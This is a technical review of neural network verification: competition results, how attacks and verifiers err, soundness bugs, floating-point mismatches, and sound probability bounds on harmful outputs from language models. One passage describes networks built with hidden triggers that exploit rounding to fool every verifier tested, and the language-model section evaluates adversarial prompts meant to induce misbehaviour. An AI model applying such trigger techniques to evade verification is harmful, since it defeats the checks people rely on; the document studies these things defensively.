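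| ml4acopf | Power grids | 0 / 6 | 17 / 62 |
| SoundnessBench | Hidden counterexamples | 0 / 45 | 11 / 14 |
| NN4Sys | Databases and video streaming | 0 / 0 | 26 / 194 |
| YOLO | Object detection | 0 / 0 | 8 / 66 |

Across these sets, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 93 percent as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,087. It proved 544 cases safe, only 34 percent as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,607. SuperSimple didn't use a graphics processor, which probably held back its proofs more than its attack. On most of these problems, a simple attack was nearly as good as the best tool at finding violations, but proving safety took much more work.

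The ReluSplitter results help to explain the difference. That set consists of existing problems, with some of the networks rewritten to have more unstable ReLUs but give the same outputs. The rewriting loosens the bounds, but PGD still searches the same function with the same slopes. SuperSimple found all 24 violations but proved fewer than a third of the safe cases.

The choice of problems also affects these numbers. The designers of the CIFAR-100 set made it harder by removing every image that CROWN could prove safe. SuperSimple relies on CROWN and its improved version, so its score of 0 out of 127 is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary images. The designers also kept some images with known counterexamples to catch unsound verifiers. An attack had presumably found those counterexamples already, which makes the score of 33 out of 33 less impressive.

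### Detection rates depend on the cases

An attack's detection rate is the share of truly unsafe cases in which it finds a violation. The same program, SuperSimple, had a detection rate of 100 percent on safeNLP and 0 percent on SoundnessBench. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where PGD would have trouble finding them. SuperSimple also missed every known violation in one other set, ml4acopf, whose designers had adjusted the problems until a simple version of PGD no longer found counterexamples easily.

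Averaging over many sets does not solve this problem. Almost two thirds of the violations SuperSimple found were in safeNLP. Without that set, its total falls from 93 to 81 percent of α,β-CROWN's. If safeNLP is kept and the main-track sets in which SuperSimple solved nothing are added, the figure is 85 percent. None of these figures is the detection rate of PGD in general.

The choice of attack matters just as much when the cases stay the same. On the 45 known violations in SoundnessBench, PyRAT found 7, NeuralSAT 13, n2v 14, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN all 45. n2v also uses PGD, so two programs that use the same basic method can have quite different detection rates. The number of steps and restarts, the step size and the exact score they minimize can all affect the rate.

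Which of two attacks is better can also depend on the set of problems. The next table compares SuperSimple with SobolBox on three sets where the verifiers settled every problem, so the number of violations is known.

| Problem set | Number of inputs | Violations | Found by SuperSimple | Found by SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |

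With five inputs, sampling covers the space fairly well, and SobolBox found more violations than PGD. PGD, which follows the slope, was much more effective on safeNLP, where there are 30 inputs and the samples are far apart. The SAT ReLU problems have even more inputs, but their counterexamples consist only of zeros and ones. SobolBox is the better choice there because it has a special mode that rounds its samples to 0 or 1, while PGD moves through fractions, which cannot be counterexamples. Results from safeNLP alone would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing an attack for SAT ReLU.

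An attack's detection rate therefore depends on the cases it is measured on. A rate measured on image classifiers may be badly wrong for an aircraft controller. A developer who wants to treat a failed attack as evidence of safety needs to know how often that attack, with the same settings, finds violations in similar systems that are known to be unsafe.

Even a measured rate of how many violations an attack finds is often too high, because it counts only the violations that some tool has found. In the Challenging Certified Training set, SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 11 violations, but Vibecheck's included one that every other tool had missed, so there were at least 12. Many problems in that set are still undecided and could contain more. The violations no tool has found are likely to be the hardest to find, and leaving them out makes every attack look better.

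### When a hit is genuine

A counterexample is supposed to be easy to check, but rounding close to the limit can make one program calculate a violation where another doesn't. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that broke the limits of the specification by a small, fixed amount.

That tolerance could make two contradictory answers correct. Suppose a network computes y = 1.00005 − x for x between 0 and 1, and y must be positive. The lowest output is 0.00005, at x = 1, so the network is safe and a verifier can prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a falsifier could submit x = 1.0001, where the output is −0.00005. This counterexample is valid only for the input range widened by the tolerance, so it doesn't refute the proof for the original range.

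For 2026, Ladner and colleagues stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the outputs against the requirement.

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside C | Violates the requirement | 10 points, and any tool that answered "safe" is wrong |
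| Inside C | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 points, with no effect on other tools |
| Inside C | Misses a violation by more than 0.0001 | −150 points |
| Outside C, even slightly | Any | −150 points |

Under these rules x = 1.0001 is invalid. But the falsifier could submit x = 1, where the output misses a violation by only 0.00005, and receive 10 points. The verifier would also receive 10 for its proof. So contradictory answers can still both score, but a near miss no longer counts as evidence against a proof. A count of violations from the competition's data should exclude the near misses.

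Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has rounding errors. Using the same software each time makes the result repeatable, but a counterexample very close to the limit might disappear on another machine. A safety case is about the deployed system, so an engineer should rerun the counterexample there. Continuing the search after the score first reaches zero also helps, because a counterexample with a score of −0.2, like the one at the bottom of the dip, will remain a counterexample despite any ordinary rounding error.

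### Answering "safe" from samples

SobolBox searches for counterexamples, but it also returns "safe" when no value between the lowest and highest outputs it has found would be a violation. Unlike the ranges from bound propagation, this range covers only the outputs found, so the true range may be wider. Its developer describes the "safe" results as "high-confidence but unsound". On the network with the narrow dip, a search that missed the dip would find a lowest output of 0.3 and return "safe".

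These answers were usually correct in the competition. SobolBox received points for 204 of them, as well as for 355 counterexamples. It solved all 60 problems in LinearizeNN, which have four inputs, and all 32 in TLL Verify Bench, which have two. Several verifiers also solved every problem in those sets, so SobolBox's answers there were right. It scored 100, the same as the tools that had proved their answers. On ACAS Xu it gave 115 correct "safe" answers and no wrong ones, but it usually took about 66 seconds to answer "safe" where α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for a proof.

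On the cGAN set, in which a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, SobolBox answered 19 of the 21 problems correctly and received penalties on the other two. The correct answers earned 190 points and the penalties deducted 300, so it scored zero for the set. The organisers accepted nine of its "safe" answers, one more than α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck or PyRAT proved. They accept such an answer if no tool produces a valid counterexample, even if nobody has proved it. SobolBox finished twelfth of thirteen overall, after coming last of seven in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues reported.

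SobolBox gave "safe" answers in five sets, which contain 89 known violations. It found 82 of them and scored zero on five others, the score for an "unknown" answer or a timeout. The remaining two were the cGAN penalties, so at most two of the 89 unsafe cases received a false certificate. This low rate also depends on the cases, because most of these problems have only a few inputs. In safeNLP, where SobolBox missed 459 of the 662 violations, it gave no "safe" answers that earned points or penalties. If it had answered "safe" whenever its search failed, it would have issued hundreds of false certificates.

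### What the penalties were for

A penalty can mean a false certificate or an invalid counterexample. The competition's detailed results mark both with the same red cross and do not show which answer the tool gave. If the case is safe, the tool must have claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The same is true if nobody knows whether the case is safe, because there was no valid counterexample to contradict a "safe" answer. If the case is unsafe, either mistake is possible.

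| Tool and problem set | Penalties | Status of the cases | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT on ACAS Xu | 3 | Safe | Invalid or missing counterexample |
| α,β-CROWN on SoundnessBench | 1 | Undecided | Invalid or missing counterexample |
| SobolBox on cGAN | 2 | Unsafe | Either |
| SuperSimple on SAT ReLU | 14 | Unsafe | Either |

For SobolBox, a wrong "safe" answer is the more likely explanation, because it bases its "safe" answers on samples and gave nine other wrong ones in the same set. The results do not confirm this.

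SuperSimple's penalties are harder to explain. Its bounds are sound in exact arithmetic, so it should never certify an unsafe network. But a counterexample in SAT ReLU must consist of exact zeros and ones, so a small rounding error could invalidate it. Rounding could also push a calculated bound to the wrong side of the limit. If all 14 penalties were for invalid counterexamples, PGD came close to a violation in 48 of the 50 unsafe cases. If they were all for wrong proofs, SuperSimple falsely certified 14 of the 50 unsafe cases. The raw answer files would show which happened.

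α,β-CROWN's single penalty cost it first place on SoundnessBench. It solved 59 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 53, but the lost 150 points left it with 440 to Vibecheck's 530.

Agate, an early version of a verifier by David Shriver, lost the most points to mistakes. It received 955 penalties and no credit for any counterexample. Shriver attributes much of this to a late bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission, which made them invalid. On safeNLP alone, Agate had 661 penalties and finished with −97,530 points. If all 661 had been valid counterexamples, it would have scored 8,230, the same as SuperSimple. Its attack may have been just as good, but nobody could confirm any violation without valid inputs to run.

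## Certificates that turn out to be wrong

The organisers of VNN-COMP exposed Agate's invalid counterexamples simply by running them. A wrong certificate contains no input to run, so it can go unnoticed until somebody finds a counterexample. Even a verifier that uses a sound method can mislead its users in three ways:

- The program contains a bug, so it does not carry out the method correctly.
- The deployed system computes something different from the mathematical network that the verifier analysed.
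- The proof is correct, but the specification leaves out something that matters.

A certificate can be false because of a bug or a mismatch. It can also be true but based on a poor specification, in which case people may think it covers more than it does.

### Planting counterexamples to catch bugs

When two verifiers disagree, running the network on the claimed counterexample shows which one is faulty, as *DelBugV* (2023) describes. But on the hardest problems, one verifier may return "safe" while every other tool times out, so there is no counterexample to run.

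Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by training networks whose counterexamples they already knew. They generated random inputs with random labels from two classes, then let each input value change by up to ε (0.2 or 0.5), which gave a box of permitted inputs around each starting point. In half the boxes, they picked a random point close to a corner and trained the network to misclassify it. They planted nothing in the other boxes, so developers could not assume every problem was unsafe.

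The training minimised the sum of two losses. The first pushed the score of the wrong label above that of the right label at the planted point, but only until the lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find. The second was an adversarial training loss on the inputs that PGD found in every box. Correcting the network's answers on the latest inputs often made it wrong on earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the inputs from the last 300 rounds together.

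They trained 26 networks with ten planted counterexamples each. They then attacked every box with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and dropped the 54 boxes in which an attack succeeded, leaving 206 hidden counterexamples. On the two networks where they measured it, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 and 0.00073. The violations are therefore very narrow, like the dip in the previous section.

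A verifier that returns "safe" for any of these 206 boxes has issued a false certificate. Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per box. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting the network's activation functions (such as ReLUs) and once splitting the inputs. They also ran two versions of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

| Verifier | False certificates | Networks affected |
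|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Vision transformers (19) and tanh (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None |

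PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the 20 boxes for vision transformers, image classifiers built as transformers. PyRAT also found none of the planted counterexamples, so it left all 186 of its boxes undecided.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both verifiers use to calculate bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window across an image and replace the values inside it with their average. The library treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different amount, so that neighbouring windows overlapped or left gaps, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

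Agreement between verifiers that share code is weaker evidence than it looks. On one pooling network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both certified all nine unsafe boxes as safe when they split activations, so checking one tool's answers with the other would not have revealed the errors.

These numbers depend on which layers the test includes, so they are not general error rates. No verifier issued a false certificate on the 137 boxes for ReLU networks without pooling or attention. SoundnessBench can show that a verifier is unsound, but a clean result does not prove it sound, because the benchmark would not detect a bug in a type of layer it does not contain.

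Planted counterexamples also cannot reveal when a tool wrongly reports violations, because every planted case is unsafe. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* tests for that error with problems that are safe by construction. These problems exposed an implementation bug and several concerns about numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

Some bugs arise before the verifier calculates any bounds. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) attributes all 35 of NeuralSAT's penalties that year to constraints the tool had parsed incorrectly. (A footnote places them in the NN4Sys set, but the detailed results show them in the traffic-sign set.) A tool that misreads a constraint can correctly prove a different specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of the competition's file format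 had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

### Two perfect scores on vision transformers

One VNN-COMP problem set has 200 problems on two small vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The α,β-CROWN team designed the set and removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts, and every image that a simple version of CROWN could prove safe. The remaining images are hard to prove safe, and any counterexamples that exist are hard to find.

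In 2023, Marabou answered "safe" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 79. No tool produced a counterexample, so Marabou received full marks. The organisers later noted in the results that Marabou's answers had a soundness problem, caused by an issue in Gurobi, the commercial optimisation program it relied on. Marabou had finished second overall with 594.1 points, including 100 from this set, and would have finished fourth without them.

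The note does not show how many of the 200 answers were wrong. On SoundnessBench, the same version of Marabou certified 19 of the 20 vision-transformer boxes that contained planted counterexamples, which gives an idea of how unreliable those answers were. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown.

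Results on the same problem set were similar in 2026. Again, no tool produced a counterexample. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered "safe" on all 200 problems, followed by α,β-CROWN with 123, Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. At most 77 of ACT's answers therefore lack support from any other verifier, and Ladner and colleagues do not settle whether those answers are right. They repeat the designers' warning that this set may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because the filtering removed most of the problems with counterexamples.

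ACT's other results are mixed. It proved 90 of the 96 safe cases in ReluSplitter and received no penalties. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it proved only 35 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On Dist Shift, the set of slanted digits, it correctly returned "safe" for all 64 safe cases but received penalties on seven of the eight unsafe ones. Each penalty could be for a false certificate or an invalid counterexample. If all seven were for false certificates, ACT returned "safe" for 71 of the 72 problems, which would be a good reason to doubt its perfect score on the vision transformers.

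None of this shows that any particular proof is wrong, since ACT may have a better method for transformers. Running ACT on the vision transformers from SoundnessBench would be a quick test, because a "safe" answer on any of the 20 planted boxes would expose a bug.

### When the deployed network computes something else

Neural networks run on hardware that rounds numbers, while most verifiers analyse an idealised network with exact arithmetic. The difference is usually tiny, but it can be made large on purpose. Consider a network that outputs

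y = 0.3 − 0.5t, where t = 1 − ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴),

and must keep y positive. In exact arithmetic t is 0, so y is always 0.3 and the network is safe.

Single-precision arithmetic, a common choice for neural networks, keeps only 24 binary digits of each number. The number 2²⁴ + 1, or 16,777,217, needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0 instead of 1, so t is 1, y is −0.2, and every input violates the specification. Double precision stores 16,777,217 exactly, so a verifier that calculates in double precision finds that t is 0 and certifies the network. Its proof is correct for the mathematical network.

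The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision with rounding downwards, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while evaluating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 the same way gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms of a long sum in a different order on each run, so a network can give different outputs for the same input on the same machine.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the exact network, from *practical soundness*, which concerns the outputs the deployed system can produce. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Careful rounding inside the verifier helps only if the verifier's calculation matches the deployed one. In the example, a verifier that works in single precision, follows the deployed system's order of operations and rounds each range outwards finds that y lies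 between −0.2 and 0.8, and correctly returns "unknown". But if the order can vary between runs, the verifier has to allow for every order that might occur, which they argue takes far more computation.

They also built classifiers with hidden triggers that detect the precision or order of operations in a particular environment. Such a classifier can switch its labels in that environment but behaves normally elsewhere. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. An attacker must know a lot about the deployment environment and be able to alter the network, so this is mainly a danger for developers who verify models from someone else. A test on the deployed system would almost immediately expose a trigger that affects most inputs, but the same test on a different machine might not.

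Rounding can also break a specification in a network that nobody has tampered with. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls when x rises. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.0000029 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that the function never decreases is therefore false for the program that runs. An error of this size would not matter to a certificate whose lower bound on the safety score is 0.3, but it could overturn one whose bound is barely above zero.

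One way to close the gap is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested this with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 verification problems written in C with known correct answers. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, eight leading software verifiers answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and left the rest undecided. Roughly one in five of their answers was therefore wrong, and these errors included both false certificates and false alarms.

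The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some also lacked full support for standard mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying the code for those functions made little difference. But Manino and colleagues report that most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

Even a correct proof about C code depends on the compiler that translates the code for the hardware. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, helped develop GPUVerify, a tool that checks programs for graphics processors. Donaldson recalls that audiences often asked whether they could trust the compiler. Donaldson's group later tested compilers for such programs with randomly generated code and found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial products.

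A verified network can also differ from the deployed one because somebody simplified it for verification. The NN4Sys set includes networks that help a database find records. In the original design, one network's prediction determines which of several others runs next. This switch was hard to verify, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace them all. A certificate for the replacement does not cover the original system.

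### Correct proofs of the wrong requirement

The problem set MetaRoom tests whether an image classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 cases safe, but the specifications allow only tiny movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The certificates do not cover the much larger movements a robot's camera will make in ordinary use. Even within these limits, α,β-CROWN found violations in six of the remaining seven cases.

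The output requirement can also be incomplete. In the YOLO set, a network draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. A case counts as safe if, after any permitted change to the picture, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A network could meet this requirement while reporting a pedestrian who is not there. α,β-CROWN certified 66 of the 72 cases, but those certificates do not rule out extra detections, which could make a car brake for no reason.

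Specifications can be too strict as well. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* that an expert may not regard a reported counterexample as a real failure. For example, a permitted change might blur a handwritten 4 until people read it as a 9. If the network then answers "9", it violates the specification, although that answer is reasonable.

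No verifier can detect these errors, because it has only the specification to work from. People have to compare the specification with what they want. Donaldson describes how a team did this carefully for SPIR-V, a language for graphics programs. Its official rules were ambiguous and partly contradicted their designers' intentions. The team wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the written specification, test suites, an existing checking tool and the judgement of engineers at Google. Each disagreement revealed a mistake in at least one of them. The team eventually found a simpler set of rules, which became part of the official specification. For a neural network, engineers could collect inputs that people have already judged and check that the specification covers the right ones and agrees with the judgements.

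### Checking the verifier

A verifier can output a proof along with the answer "safe", and a smaller program can check the proof. For the example network in the section on branch and bound, the proof could list the two halves of the input range, the lines around each ReLU and the resulting lower bound of 0.3 in each half. The checker would confirm that the halves cover the whole range, that each line lies on the correct side of its ReLU, and that the arithmetic is right. The check would not depend on how the verifier chose the lines or the split, so a bug in that much larger part of the program could not produce a false certificate.

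One version of Marabou produces such proofs, and other researchers have used Imandra, an automated reasoning system, to build a formally verified proof checker for it. Zhou and colleagues note that this approach works only with a particular verifier and cannot test most others. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2026) deals with proofs for verifiers that work on simplified versions of a network. The proofs may be very long, since the complexity results suggest that some safe networks have no short proof. Users still have to trust the checker and the description of the network it receives.

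Another option is to prove the verifier correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, did this for the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides a region of inputs into smaller boxes. They modeled it in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that the process ends and that the boxes cover the original region without overlapping. The proof treats the programs that judge each box as outside components, which must also be sound.

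The Dafny model uses exact numbers, but the working program is written in Python and rounds them. Suppose the program divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces, calculating the start of each piece as 0.1 times the number of pieces before it and the end as the start plus 0.1. In double precision, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. The gap is far too small to matter for most networks, but the proof requires the pieces to cover the range exactly, and they no longer do. Davis and colleagues therefore run the Python program on many generated inputs and check the results against the conditions in the Dafny model. This can reveal mismatches but does not prove there are none.

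*ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing the rules that verifiers use to bound each type of layer, and a program that checks whether the rules are sound. To test the program, the researchers put mistakes into the rules of existing verifiers, such as replacing a plus with a minus or a lower bound with an upper one. The program detected the mistakes in every type of operation, usually in less than a second for the basic ones. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a related procedure that produces an example network on which the rule fails. Both methods check rules written in the language, within set limits on layer size, so they don't detect bugs that arise when a verifier's own code applies a rule differently.

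*Fuzzing* means testing a program with many generated inputs. It has worked well on verification tools for ordinary software and hardware. Donaldson reports that random C programs exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code. Donaldson's own team tested commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent, using pairs known to be equivalent. When a tool wrongly reported that a pair differed, it often gave an incorrect value for one design's output. The team could then have the tool try to prove that the design produced that value. If the proof succeeded, the tool had proved something false. Fuzzing requires no trust in the verifier's method, but it misses bugs that the generated inputs do not trigger.

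ACT uses a simpler check that compares its bounds with actual runs. In the example network, q = ReLU(x − 0.5) reaches 0.5 at x = 1. If a buggy verifier calculated an upper limit of 0.2 for q, a single run at x = 1 would expose the bug, even though the network's output there is 0.3, which is safe. This makes many bugs easier to find, because a tester needs only a value outside its bounds, not a counterexample to the specification. The check still depends on which inputs the tester tries, so its inclusion in ACT does not settle the question about ACT's vision-transformer proofs.

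The next table shows whether each remedy would expose three of the errors described above.

| Remedy | Pooling bug in auto_LiRPA | Single-precision trigger | Tiny camera movements in MetaRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proof checker | Yes, if the checker handles pooling correctly | No, if the proof assumes exact arithmetic | No |
| Proof that the bounding rules are sound | Only if it covers the code that runs | No, if the proof assumes exact arithmetic | No |
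| Networks with known counterexamples | Yes, this is how it came to light | Yes, for environments the testers thought of | No |
| Comparing runs with bounds | Yes, if a sampled value falls outside the wrong bounds | Yes, if the runs use the deployed system | No |

How much harm these bugs cause in practice is uncertain. Donaldson sees a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software, because a defect can undermine the guarantees they offer, but is "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are. This doubt has some basis, because a bug does harm only if the tool certifies an unsafe system, people rely on the certificate, and no other test finds the problem first. Zhou and colleagues had to hide counterexamples very carefully to expose the pooling bug, and they do not report that it led anyone to deploy an unsafe system.

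The doubt is less convincing when somebody has a reason to exploit the bug. An attacker who knows that a verifier mishandles certain pooling layers can build an unsafe network that exploits them, just as Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding. A low rate of false certificates on ordinary networks would then do little to reassure a developer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network.

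## Certificates and probability bounds for language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It can therefore give many different responses to the same prompt, whereas the image classifiers in the earlier sections always give the same answer for the same image. So a specification for a language model usually has to state how often an unacceptable response may occur.

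By late 2026, researchers had proved limits on that frequency for models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each proof covers one fixed prompt and short responses. Other proofs concern how much the numbers inside a model, usually in a single layer, can change when the input changes slightly.

### How BEAVER explores the possible responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies branch and bound to the responses a model might give. The user supplies a prompt and a program that accepts or rejects finished responses. BEAVER calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the program would accept the model's response.

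It keeps the possible responses in a tree, in which each branch adds one token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the probability that the response starts that way. BEAVER repeats these steps:

1. Take the most probable branch that is still unsettled.
2. If it is a finished response, run the checking program and mark the response as accepted or rejected.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and add a branch for each token.

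At any point, the limits are

lower limit = total probability of the accepted responses,

upper limit = 1 − total probability of the rejected responses.

The gap between the two limits is the total probability of the unsettled branches. One limit is computed as if all the responses in those branches were acceptable, and the other as if none were. The true probability therefore lies between the limits no matter when BEAVER stops.

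Wadhwa and colleagues work through an example in which a user asks for a command that lists all the files in a directory. The checking program rejects any response containing "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions), or the path to the system's password file.

| What BEAVER does | Model runs so far | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands the empty response into "ls" (0.60), "echo" (0.15), "rm" (0.12) and others (0.13) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
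| Expands "ls" and "ls -la" | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts the finished responses "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" (0.18) | 3 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Expands "echo", "rm", "echo ~" and "rm -rf" | 7 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Accepts "echo ~" (0.10) | 7 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Expands "rm -rf /home", then rejects it as a finished response (0.09) | 8 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here because no unsettled branch has a probability above 0.08, the tolerance in this example. The probabilities of the unsettled branches still add up to 0.33, which is the gap between the upper and lower limits.

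The experiments count a prompt as safe if the probability of an acceptable response is at least 0.9, and as risky if it is lower. In the example, 0.9 lies between the lower and upper limits, so the answer is "open", which corresponds to "unknown". But the checking program rejects every response that starts with "rm" or "chmod", so BEAVER can reject those two branches as soon as they appear. That lowers the upper limit to 0.83, which proves the prompt risky with three fewer model runs. This shortcut works only for checks where no continuation can make a rejected beginning acceptable.

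Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch per model run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER. A beginning is at least as probable as any of its continuations, so every method has to expand all the unfinished branches whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. Another method may still be better at settling whether prompts are safe or risky. In one test on 300 coding prompts, a rule that favoured branches near earlier violations settled 178, compared with 157 for BEAVER, although it used 30 percent more runs.

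### What BEAVER settled, and what it left unknown

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all of which anyone can download. They used three tasks:

- In the privacy task, the model completes a person's email address, and the check rejects any of 3,294 real addresses from the emails of the company Enron. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
- In the coding task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and the check rejects code that matches a list of insecure patterns. The limit is 32 tokens.
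- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and the check rejects the response if a classifier called Detoxify scores any part of it, from the start, at 0.5 or more. The limit is again 32 tokens.

Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a sampling verifier that draws complete responses, checks them and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Both programs had the same maximum number of model runs. Each row of the table combines the results for all five models, so it covers 1,500 cases.

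| Task | Risky (BEAVER) | Safe (BEAVER) | Unknown (BEAVER) | Unknown (sampling verifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 768 | 641 | 91 (6%) | 96 (6%) |
| Coding | 592 | 214 | 694 (46%) | 889 (59%) |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 (21%) | 1,172 (78%) |

BEAVER did best on toxicity, where it certified as risky 7.6 times as many cases as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On coding it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy it certified no more, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many runs as BEAVER.

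Sampling is inefficient for this purpose because each response takes one model run per token and a repeated response adds nothing to the total. Long responses tend to have tiny probabilities, so the bounds tighten slowly. BEAVER can reject every continuation of a toxic beginning at once, while the sampling verifier checks only complete responses. This may explain part of BEAVER's lead on toxicity.

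The 7.6 figure would probably be much smaller against an ordinary statistical test, which counts bad responses and accepts a small chance of error. Suppose 10 of 20 sampled responses are toxic. If the true rate were 10 percent or less, 10 or more toxic responses would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. Sampling 20 responses takes at most 640 model runs, compared with the roughly 540 that BEAVER used per toxicity prompt. For three of the five models, more than half of responses to the toxicity prompts were toxic on average, so a statistical test would settle many of these cases easily. BEAVER's advantage is that its answer has no sampling error.

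"Safe" is also a weak claim here, because a prompt counts as safe even if one response in ten contains a real person's email address. A stricter threshold would be harder to prove, because the total probability of the unsettled branches would have to be lower. For the smallest model on the coding task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the unknown cases from 176 to 99 out of 300, but raised the average number of model runs from 219 to 6,126.

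The limits are sound for the probabilities BEAVER receives from the model, but rounding can change those probabilities slightly. Wadhwa and colleagues mention this as one reason two sets of their results differ by up to two prompts per category. It is another example of the gap between theoretical and practical soundness, though it matters only when a limit is very close to 0.9.

### Certificates of unsafety

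A "risky" result from BEAVER proves that the model fails the requirement, whereas the certificates in the earlier sections proved only safety. Seeing one harmful response does not refute a claim that fewer than one response in a million is harmful. But if the exact probabilities of different harmful responses add up to more than one in a million, the claim is false, whatever the remaining responses contain.

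A sound lower bound on the probability of harm is therefore a certificate of unsafety for that prompt if it is above the permitted rate. A sound upper bound proves the model safe for the prompt if it is at or below that rate. If neither bound meets its condition, the answer is "unknown". The lower bound requires only enough harmful responses for their total probability to exceed the permitted rate, while the upper bound has to account for nearly everything the model could write.

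In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues search for the lower bound directly. They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt and calculate the average difference in the model's internal numbers between the two groups. The search then favours branches that are fairly probable and whose internal numbers resemble those of the harmful group. When a check finds that a partial response is already harmful, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total.

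If the internal numbers guide the search poorly, it finds less harm, but the total is still a valid lower bound as long as the search never counts a branch twice. The published pseudocode does not ensure this, because its second stage does not remove a branch after counting it. A program that followed the pseudocode literally could add the same harm repeatedly and report too high a bound.

The experiments tested four prompts on small and medium-sized models, with ten combinations of sampling settings for each prompt. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search found a lower bound above zero in 38 of the 40 cases. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses in any of them. One prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for the best ways to rob a bank. With one combination of settings, the lower bound was 1.34 in a million, which refutes a claim that the model gives fewer than one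 harmful response in a million to that prompt. The statistical interval from ordinary sampling ran from 0 to 10 percent, which is too wide to confirm or refute that claim.

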